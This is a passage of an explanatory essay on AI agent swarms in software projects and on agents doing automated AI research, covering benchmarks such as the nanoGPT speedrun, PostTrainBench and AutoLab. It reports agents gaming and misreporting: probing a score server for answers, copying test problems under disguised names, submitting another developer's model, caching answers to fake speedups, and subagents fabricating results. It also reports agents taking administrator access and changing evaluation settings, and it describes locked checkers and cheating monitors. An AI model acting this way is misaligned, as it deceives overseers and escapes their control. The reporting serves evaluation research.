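Cursor also gave up some quality control for speed. It removed an agent that had checked and merged the other agents' changes. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, which would have left that agent 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. With that requirement in place, a single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

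The agents ran for about a week without human help and wrote over a million lines of code. In an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin estimated that 2,000 agents ran at the peak, about 300 per machine.

The browser was less impressive than its size suggests. Two days after Cursor announced it, a developer tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The developer's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), adds that none of the last 100 commits seemed to compile cleanly. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading pages from Wikipedia, GitHub and CNN, somewhat slowly and with JavaScript turned off. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works".

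The developer who had found the errors then built a basic browser in three days, using one agent and 20,000 lines of code, according to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). This browser relied on the operating system to draw text and images, and the two browsers may differ in what they can do. Still, a million lines of code is weak evidence of how much Cursor's agents achieved.

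### A better test of Cursor's agents

A later experiment is more informative because Cursor could score the result on an existing set of tests. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to SQLite's code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then checked the new program on millions of database queries with known answers, a test it had never told the agents about.

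Cursor compared the system that had built the browser with a redesigned one, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system's databases answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old system's answered 11% to 77%. Every combination of models eventually reached 100% in the new system, at a cost of $1,339 to $10,565.

The old system wasted much of its effort on conflicts. Cursor paused its run with Grok 4.5 early because the conflicts kept multiplying.

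| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | just under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Giving each worker a private copy had only postponed the conflicts until the agents merged their work. Some planners had also unknowingly built the same component, which left the old version with three separate SQL packages. In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. If a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent splits it.

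Cursor made these changes together, so the comparison can't show which helped most. The query test doesn't measure whether the database is fast or survives a crash. The design also doesn't work equally well with every model. GPT-5.6 Sol went into runaway spirals, and Cursor left it out of the comparison because there was no time to adjust the prompts.

### Anthropic's C compiler

A simpler arrangement worked for a smaller group. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked without a planner to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Each agent had its own copy of the code in its own container, an isolated environment with separate files. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git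 forced the second to choose another.

These locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each covered a single task instead of a file that every agent needed, and because Git enforced them. Sixteen agents also have fewer collisions than hundreds do.

The agents worked well in parallel as long as they had many separate failing tests to work on. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel using GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files using the new compiler. Any failure therefore had to come from those files, and different agents could fix bugs in different files.

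The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, compares the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner found nothing novel in it and thinks that some design choices served the tests at the expense of code they didn't cover.

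### Why research is harder to share

Cursor and Anthropic chose projects that suit a large group of agents. Browsers, databases and compilers have detailed specifications and, like bug fixes, they can be tested quickly and kept under version control. A million lines of code take up only tens of megabytes, so hundreds of agents can each have a copy.

Translating an existing program suits large agent projects especially well, because the old version defines what the new one should do. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a Claude model did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a JavaScript tool, in another language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

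Agents compete for hardware even in software projects. When hundreds of Cursor's agents compiled code at once, the disk became the bottleneck. The shortage of processors is much worse in research, because agents can copy the training code but still have to share the processors that run it. If 300 agents each submitted a one-day experiment to a cluster with room for eight jobs, the queue would take more than five weeks to clear, so somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running.

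Datasets and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) are often too large to copy for every agent. A checkpoint for resuming training with AdamW stores three numbers for each weight, which are the weight itself and the two running averages AdamW keeps for it. At four bytes per number, that is 12 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights, and copies for 300 agents would take 3.6 terabytes. So agents usually read the same files. If one agent cleans a dataset while another is halfway through comparing two optimizers on it, the optimizers may train on different data without any error message.

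An evaluation set loses its value as agents use it, even if they never see the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The researchers kept the test answers on a separate server that returned only a score. The agents worked out some answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They also tried many random seeds and kept the best. A limit on submissions prevented this only when it was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. In a follow-up project, Anthropic also tested the agents' methods on evaluations it had withheld from them. That gives a fair final check, but a withheld set also loses its value if researchers keep using its scores to choose between methods.

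A research group's knowledge is also scattered. The reason for a setting may be in a chat message, while the code that uses it is in an unmerged experimental branch. Agents can help collect this knowledge. Karel D'Oosterlinck, quoted in Willison (2026), uses Codex at OpenAI to prepare experiments in unfamiliar code. Codex searches Slack channels, reads the discussions, fetches experimental branches mentioned there and picks out useful changes. It writes notes with a link to each source, then uses them to set up the experiment and choose many of its settings.

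This is one user's account, and it includes no figures on how often the notes are right. Codex could copy a setting from a branch whose owner has since found a bug, and miss the message about the bug because it was in a channel Codex didn't search. A person can at least use the links to check.

### Protections and their costs

A low-priority queue stops agents from taking processors that other people need. Lambda, a company that rents out processors for AI, describes an example in *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker*. In two and a half days, Claude Code ran 468 experiments on how to get Google's Gemma 4 model to play a game like Tetris. It used only processors that would otherwise have been idle, and the cluster cancelled and requeued its jobs whenever a colleague needed them. This is a vendor's account of its own demonstration, but the arrangement is common. Interruptions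 wasted little work because each experiment took about 30 minutes. A two-day training run would lose much more unless it saved checkpoints often.

Running each experiment in its own container limits the damage from accidents. One of Carlini's agents ended its own run with a command that stopped every shell process it could reach, and on a shared machine the same command might have stopped other people's jobs. But agents that start in an empty container take a long time to orient themselves, so Carlini had them keep detailed notes on their progress. Containers also don't protect any shared storage or job queue that the agents inside them can use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept their most important logs outside the agents' containers so that no agent could delete them by accident.

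Read-only datasets prevent an agent from spoiling everyone else's experiments, but then an agent can't correct a real error it finds in the data. It can make a corrected copy, but copies fill the disk, and colleagues may use different versions of the dataset without realizing it.

Grading code needs similar protection. Lambda locked the game and its scoring program because Claude tended to discover, within a few ideas, that it could replace Gemma with a few lines of code that solved the puzzle directly. The runs in the next section with nanoGPT, a small language-model training program, also use a locked checker. If locked grading code has a bug, the agents have to work with wrong scores until a person fixes it. The lock also fails if agents gain the access needed to remove it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging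 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster during the same incident.

When a shared resource must change, a group can have one person or agent make all the changes on request. This works for a file of AdamW settings that changes once a week, because whoever edits it can wait until running comparisons have finished. Code that hundreds of agents edit at once is a poor fit, as Cursor found when it had one agent merge everyone's work.

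An experiment log records what agents have tried, including the failures. Early in Lambda's demonstration, the same settings scored 7 in one run and 3 in the next. With both results in the log, Claude began to test each idea several times and compare the medians.

The log becomes more important as agents are added. Suppose 20 agents each test an optimizer that is no better than AdamW, using different seeds. With the seed noise of 0.0082 from the earlier example, the best of the 20 runs will end about 0.015 below the average loss, which is more than the 0.01 gap the team hoped to confirm. Anyone who sees only that run will probably mistake it for a real improvement.

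But a log is useful only if agents read it, which takes time and uses up space in their context windows. In preliminary tests, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got the best results by copying every finding into each agent's container. When agents had to query a remote database instead, they searched for narrow keywords and missed findings they didn't know to look for.

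## How far do agents get when a score defines success?

Most experiments on automated AI research give the agent a score to improve. The agent changes the code, trains a model and measures the result. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and tries something else. The agent still has a stated goal and an automatic check, as it does when fixing bugs.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a minimal version called autoresearch in March 2026. According to Garry's List, it has three important files: one that never changes, one with the training code, which the agent edits, and one in which a person explains how the agent should do the research. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, so an agent can run about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time allows a fair comparison between large and small models. But the results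 apply only to one kind of machine, since a faster processor gets through more training in five minutes.

Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as writing that a swarm of agents can work this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a proxy that is faster to compute, such as the score of a smaller network. In the optimizer example, an agent would instead test whether an edit lowers the loss after five minutes of training. But if the agent runs each experiment only once, a run can set the record by chance, and the agent will then discard real improvements that score below it.

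### The nanoGPT speedrun

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger version of this loop. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models. The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Agents had to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training, in as few training steps as they could.

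Each run used eight dedicated Nvidia H200 processors, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a well-tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and they knew a better one existed. They had no internet access. In earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, and Prime Intellect suspected they were paying too much attention to other people's entries.

The best human entry claims 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes most of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record:

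$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}=\frac{564}{690}\approx 81.7\%$$

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Steps needed at the end | Share of gap closed | Agent time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
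| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The percentages are large because the whole gap is small. The human record cuts the number of steps by only 21%, and Fable 5 cut it by 17%. The human figure is a little uncertain because the record was still an unreviewed claim. Prime Intellect's check is also stricter than the contest's, which had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than Prime Intellect's check required. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter check, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

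The table doesn't show which of the top two models is better. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold were typically about 54 steps apart, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Fable 5 then worked three times as long as Opus 5. Both models led GPT-5.5 by nearly 190 steps or more, which is too much to attribute to chance.

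### A checker that agents can't edit

To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times, using random seeds it can't change. A locked program then accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries.

The margin also gives an idea of how noisy the runs are. If the noise follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation of a single run is therefore about

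$$\frac{3.28-3.27859}{3.09}\times\sqrt{8}\approx 0.0013.$$

That is half the smallest seed noise mentioned so far, but many of the improvements the agents were looking for were small too.

Prime Intellect made the rules this strict because models in earlier runs had exploited looser ones, for example by choosing how many runs to average so that a recipe passed. This time, a separate language model checked every hour for cheating in each run. It found none in hundreds of reports, and Prime Intellect switched it off.

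### What separated strong models from weak ones

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, including limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The models differed much more in how they ran their experiments.

The weaker agents often dropped a whole family of ideas after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a technique called row normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Kimi K3 was more careful when it tried SOAP, an existing optimizer, and got a loss of 4.79 instead of about 3.31. It reproduced the problem on a tiny artificial example and found that SOAP's updates pointed almost at right angles to the gradient. It rejected SOAP only after fixing the bug, when the loss had fallen to 3.57 but was still too high.

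Measuring the noise also helped. The rulebook gave the agents an estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered something Prime Intellect had deliberately left out: training the same recipe twice from the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because the processors' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. Roughly,

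$$\text{loss}=\text{effect of recipe}+\text{effect of seed}+\text{hardware noise}.$$

If an agent trains two recipes with the same seed, subtracting one loss from the other cancels the seed's effect and leaves only the much smaller hardware noise. Halving the standard deviation of a comparison this way lets the agent detect the same difference with a quarter as many runs. The effect cancels only to the extent that a seed that lowers one recipe's loss also lowers the other's, so the eight-seed check is still necessary.

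The best models also revisited old results, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. After other parts of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 set a record by retuning β2, which controls how quickly an optimizer's running average discounts old gradients. Kimi K3 removed two features that had helped it set its previous record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

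One agent noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that one of its subagents had edited the shared folder. It later told its subagents only to analyze, not to edit files or start runs.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found this surprising because the models seemed to understand optimizers well, and could not tell whether the cause was the speedrun or the models. Even without internet access, the models could still draw on their training data. All the winning techniques resemble published ones, and some models were trained on more recent papers, which may explain part of the gap between the models.

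Agents did much worse on NanoGPT-Bench, a similar test by Intology. According to Prime Intellect's summary, the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 processors, also without internet, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. This figure and the 81.7% cover different stretches of human work, so they don't conflict. The choice of model may also matter, since GPT-5.5 closed less than 10% of the gap in Prime Intellect's own study.

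### Post-training a small model

After its initial training on text, a language model needs further training, called post-training, to become a useful assistant. In March, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to agents. Each agent receives a base model with up to about 4 billion parameters, one test to prepare it for and ten hours on a single H100 processor. It can use the internet but gets no starter code or training data. There are four base models and seven tests, including competition mathematics, medical advice and function calling (writing correct commands for software tools). The agent's score is the finished model's result on the test. A language model checks for cheating, and an agent caught cheating gets only the original base model's score.

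Claude Opus 4.6 did best in March, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Tripling the base score is a modest achievement, because the base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Without those examples, they often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions.

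Agents have since passed that level. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The paper's own scaffold reached 39.0% with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 31.7% in Claude Code. In the scaffold's planning stage, the agent chooses possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. It then changes only one part of the training process per experiment, so that it can tell what caused a gain. On the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage and to 34.2% without the one-change rule.

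TrainExplorer's models scored 92% on function calling, compared with 85% for the developers' versions. They remain far behind in competition mathematics and creative writing, which together account for about 60% of the remaining gap in the weighted average. Agents have one advantage in this comparison because they train a model for a single test, while developers need one that can do many things. But developers' post-training can take thousands of processor hours, compared with the agents' ten.

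The agents in the March study rarely questioned their choice of method. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and spent their effort on the examples and settings. Many also stopped after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in under ten.

Opus 4.6 was also caught most often training on test material, in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names, which hid the copying. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one model and submitted the developer's version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it must not use OpenAI's interface to generate training data, but more than four hours later it used the interface for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context window.

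Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) applied the same kind of loop to a safety research question. Its agents also sometimes raised their scores without improving the training method.

### Faster programs and published baselines

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, tested agents on a wider range of work. The benchmark has 36 tasks, which include speeding up sorting and encryption programs, solving algorithmic puzzles, and training models. Every task starts with a program that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the agent has between 2 and 12 hours. A hidden checker compares its result with the starting program and with a solution by a human expert. For speed, the score is

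$$s=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $m_B$, $m_R$ and $m$ are the running times of the starting program, the expert's and the agent's. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 10, an agent scores 0.5 by matching the expert and 1 by getting down to one second. Tasks with a bounded measure of quality use a different scale, on which matching the expert scores 1, so the average score can't be read as a share of human performance.

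In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. Xu and colleagues found that persistence mattered more than the quality of the first attempt. The agents that did well kept measuring and editing, while others quit early or used up their time without a valid result.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on the same 36 tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.739, but this does not establish that it is better than Opus 4.6, because the scaffold had also changed. The later study ran all models in Claude Code and told them to save each version and keep a journal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model in both studies, rose from 0.50 to 0.652.

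On tasks that involved training models, agents almost always produced working code, scoring 0.985 out of 1 for execution. They had more trouble preserving good results and recovering from setbacks, for which they scored 0.743, the lowest score on that measure for any type of task.

Li, Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 sort each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, by type. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Only three were new approaches, and 16 exploited a flaw in the evaluation. Kimi K2.7 Code produced one of the three, a solution that predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and shifting the picture accordingly. Its components were familiar, but the usual approaches to the task don't combine them this way.

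Three may be an undercount, because people reviewed only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled as new. Speeding up a standard encryption routine also leaves little room for originality. Still, shortcuts outnumbered new ideas by five to one, even though the benchmark's designers had worked hard to prevent shortcuts. Agents can also carry shortcuts from one task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a lesson from one task and used it on another, where it computed an answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, though the routine was no faster.

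Tasks taken from published research are messier. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 machine-learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat each paper's published result. GPT-5 succeeded in 49.0% of its 12-hour runs with a scaffold that explores several solutions and backtracks from dead ends, compared with 15.6% with a plainer scaffold. The study tested only two models, both from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

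If each run had an independent 49% chance of success, GPT-5 would solve 74% of the tasks at least once in two attempts. It solved 56%, so it tended to fail repeatedly on the same papers, much as it did on METR's tasks.

Any improvement on the published figure counts as a success, even one smaller than the variation between random seeds, and a poorly tuned published method would be easy to beat. In every setting, five tasks accounted for more than half of the total improvement. The checks for cheating flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's 12-hour runs in the plainer scaffold and none in the other. Moukpe and colleagues say they did not measure how often these checks are wrong or test which part of the scaffold made the difference.

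### Do these gains count as research?

The speedrun has a good claim to be called research because people do the same work and publish it. The agents started from a tuned recipe, which many of the human papers that claimed to beat AdamW did not do, and had to confirm every record on eight seeds. The best agents also repeated borderline experiments and removed parts that no longer helped, without being told which results to doubt. If Clark is right that AI advances mainly through methodical work, an agent that can do such work for eight days is already useful.

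But people had made the most important choices beforehand. They had picked the model, the dataset, the target loss and the baseline, and they had told the agents that a better recipe existed, which a researcher with a new optimizer wouldn't know. The speedrun also counts steps and ignores how long each one takes, so an agent told to minimize steps has no reason to avoid slower ones. If Fable 5's recipe made every step 21% slower, it would save no time.

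The gains may also shrink on larger models. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimizers' lead over AdamW shrank as models got larger. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun would carry over to real training, and suggests larger speedruns as a next step. By contrast, a faster program, such as a sorting routine, is useful as it stands.

Agents' early gains may not continue. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly takes all the fruit within reach, so it does very well on a tree that only people have picked before, but much less well the next time. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort before getting stuck.

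The speedrun partly fits this picture. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first 24 hours and needed more than a week to save another 284. It slowed sharply but was still improving, and human researchers also face diminishing returns. But every model in the study started with the same easy improvements still available. Starting each new model from its predecessor's best recipe would better show whether agents can keep making research progress.

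## How far do agents get when the research question is open?

A program could score the nanoGPT speedrun because people had fixed the target in advance. Open questions, such as how to make training cheaper, have no such target, so anyone testing agents on them must first find another way to grade the answers.

### Why acceptance at a conference proves little

The earliest tests used blind peer review, in which reviewers judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two well-known cases. AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Its developers submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed in advance. Zochi, a system from Intology,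 got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

Luck plays a large part in such decisions. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The second figure is higher because it counts only papers the first committee accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of all papers and they disagree on a quarter, 12.5% of papers are accepted only by the first committee, which is half of its acceptances.

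Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes, since an agent can write a paper cheaply. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but readers can't count on every developer to do so. A reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper may also not notice that its main result is wrong. NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to check every line, and its automated matching often assigns papers to people who are not experts on the subject.

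### Grading by people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The answer wasn't online or in the agent's training data, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

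The first, the Personas question, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits through its weights. One approach is to train a model to be more formal, for example, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction $d_{\text{formal}}$ in the space of all possible weights. With a second direction for cheerfulness, one could try to set both traits at once:

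$$w = w_{\text{original}} + a\,d_{\text{formal}} + b\,d_{\text{cheerful}}$$

The agent had to find such a method, investigate whether the traits can be combined independently, and test whether they affect a behavior the training did not target.

The second question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which take labelled rows of a table as examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They give no warning when the new rows differ so much from the examples that the predictions become unreliable. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not after harmless changes, such as rescaling a column. The alarm also had to use something specific to these models.

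Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting graphics processors, its own virtual machine and internet access. It could start subagents and check how much time and money it had left. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was originally five days, but the researchers added a sixth when both agents reported that their papers still fell short and listed what they would do with more time. The researchers also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for clearer rewrites of both papers.

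Both papers failed.

| Score from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, the researchers surveyed 12 of their coauthors, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but the scaffold fault was the only such obstacle.

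The first hypotheses were also good. Both graders found them similar to their own initial ideas. The Personas agent also produced a small result that its grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, considered new. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

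The agents also rejected flattering results that didn't hold up. The Personas agent's headline claim was that its method beat a rival one, but the advantage disappeared when the agent gave the rival the same training budget. Unequal training budgets have inflated many claims about optimizers. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

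### Where the projects went wrong

The researchers told both agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but allowed a subagent to waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It ran a quick test of the first, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never found another direction.

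The agents rejected ideas too quickly given how weak their tests were. They relied on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, which can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a new optimizer ends 0.01 below AdamW, and the seed noise is 0.0082, as in the earlier example. An agent that trains each optimizer once and looks for a gap of two standard deviations will miss the improvement 87% of the time. It would need 11 runs of each optimizer to detect the improvement 80% of the time. The agents in the shadow evaluations also tested their most ambitious ideas first, so weak tests eliminated those and left the least interesting ones.

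The TabPFN agent then drew a much broader conclusion than its tests supported. It had tried a few signals from inside the model, such as where the model's attention went, and none worked better than methods that ignore the model's internals. From this, it argued in a paper that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded it, agreed from experience that these particular signals don't work but called the general claim "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Nguyen found that the alarm was largely a copy of published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

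Africa had similar complaints about the Personas paper. The agent had chosen five traits without giving a good reason, and its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so this measure could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was.

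The AI reviewers had pointed out many of these problems. Over at least fifteen rounds of revision, the referee subagent never recommended acceptance. It criticized one paper for its "hand-picked" traits and the other for drawing a sweeping conclusion from six statistics. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Part of the difficulty was that the reviews listed serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also paid too much attention to the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

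If the referee subagent can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. These runs don't show whether it can, because both papers were poor and a referee that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Neither agent started over. Both could have given the question to a subagent whose context window didn't contain the failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents this way. They also left most of their budgets for model use unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own referee. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't know how much they can do in an hour. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it learned about deadlines from text written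 by people, who work much more slowly.

The agents lost track of some instructions as they worked. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the reviewing tools, but only one agent used its credit. The researchers blame compaction for much of this, as in the other long runs where agents forgot their rules.

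### How much do two rejections prove?

Two failures are too few to show how often agents would succeed. The surveyed coauthors' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%. If that estimate was right, both papers would still fail 49% of the time, and an agent that succeeded on half of all questions would fail on both 25% of the time. The logs are better evidence than the scores because early commitment, weak tests and unused feedback appeared in both projects, though the subjects were quite different.

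The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and both coauthored the evaluation. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer could not have written. But most of the criticisms don't depend on knowing the original study, and the referee subagent made several of them after seeing only the finished paper. Africa also gave the Personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, so the graders did not mark everything down.

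Crashes in the scaffold, OpenClaw, are a more serious worry, but they are probably not the main explanation for the failures. OpenClaw handled Anthropic's reasoning models badly and crashed repeatedly. Each time, the researchers' fix restarted the session with a short summary, so the agent lost the context it had built up. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and only five times in the Personas run, yet both runs failed in similar ways.

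As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent did clearly better in finding a real dataset to work with, and it stated its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left, so a rule against stopping early would not have helped. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and little remained when the agent began to test one at a larger scale.

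The results with the second scaffold make it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but a scaffold designed for research might do better than either. When the survey asked whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed a failed run, three of the 12 coauthors said yes and eight said maybe. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that better scaffolds help. Agents tried to beat the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Simple add-ons for generating ideas, managing experiments and following scheduled checklists raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents also tried more varied ideas that drew on the relevant scientific field. However, these tasks are scored, so an agent can see at once whether an idea from a checklist helped.

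Improving a scaffold for open questions is harder. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to fix the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much the same mistake the research agents had made. More reasoning helped somewhat. Opus 4.8 ran without reasoning in the pilots and produced much worse literature reviews and papers, but the underlying failures were the same.

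The design also required a paper at the end, so an agent that had found nothing could not say so and stop. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent to overstate its negative result, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave up on new approaches after 14 hours. The original authors had months, but extra days would probably have led the agents to run more robustness checks on the same weak idea. The graders' main complaints were about the choice of data and experiments, and the OpenClaw agents left most of their money unspent.

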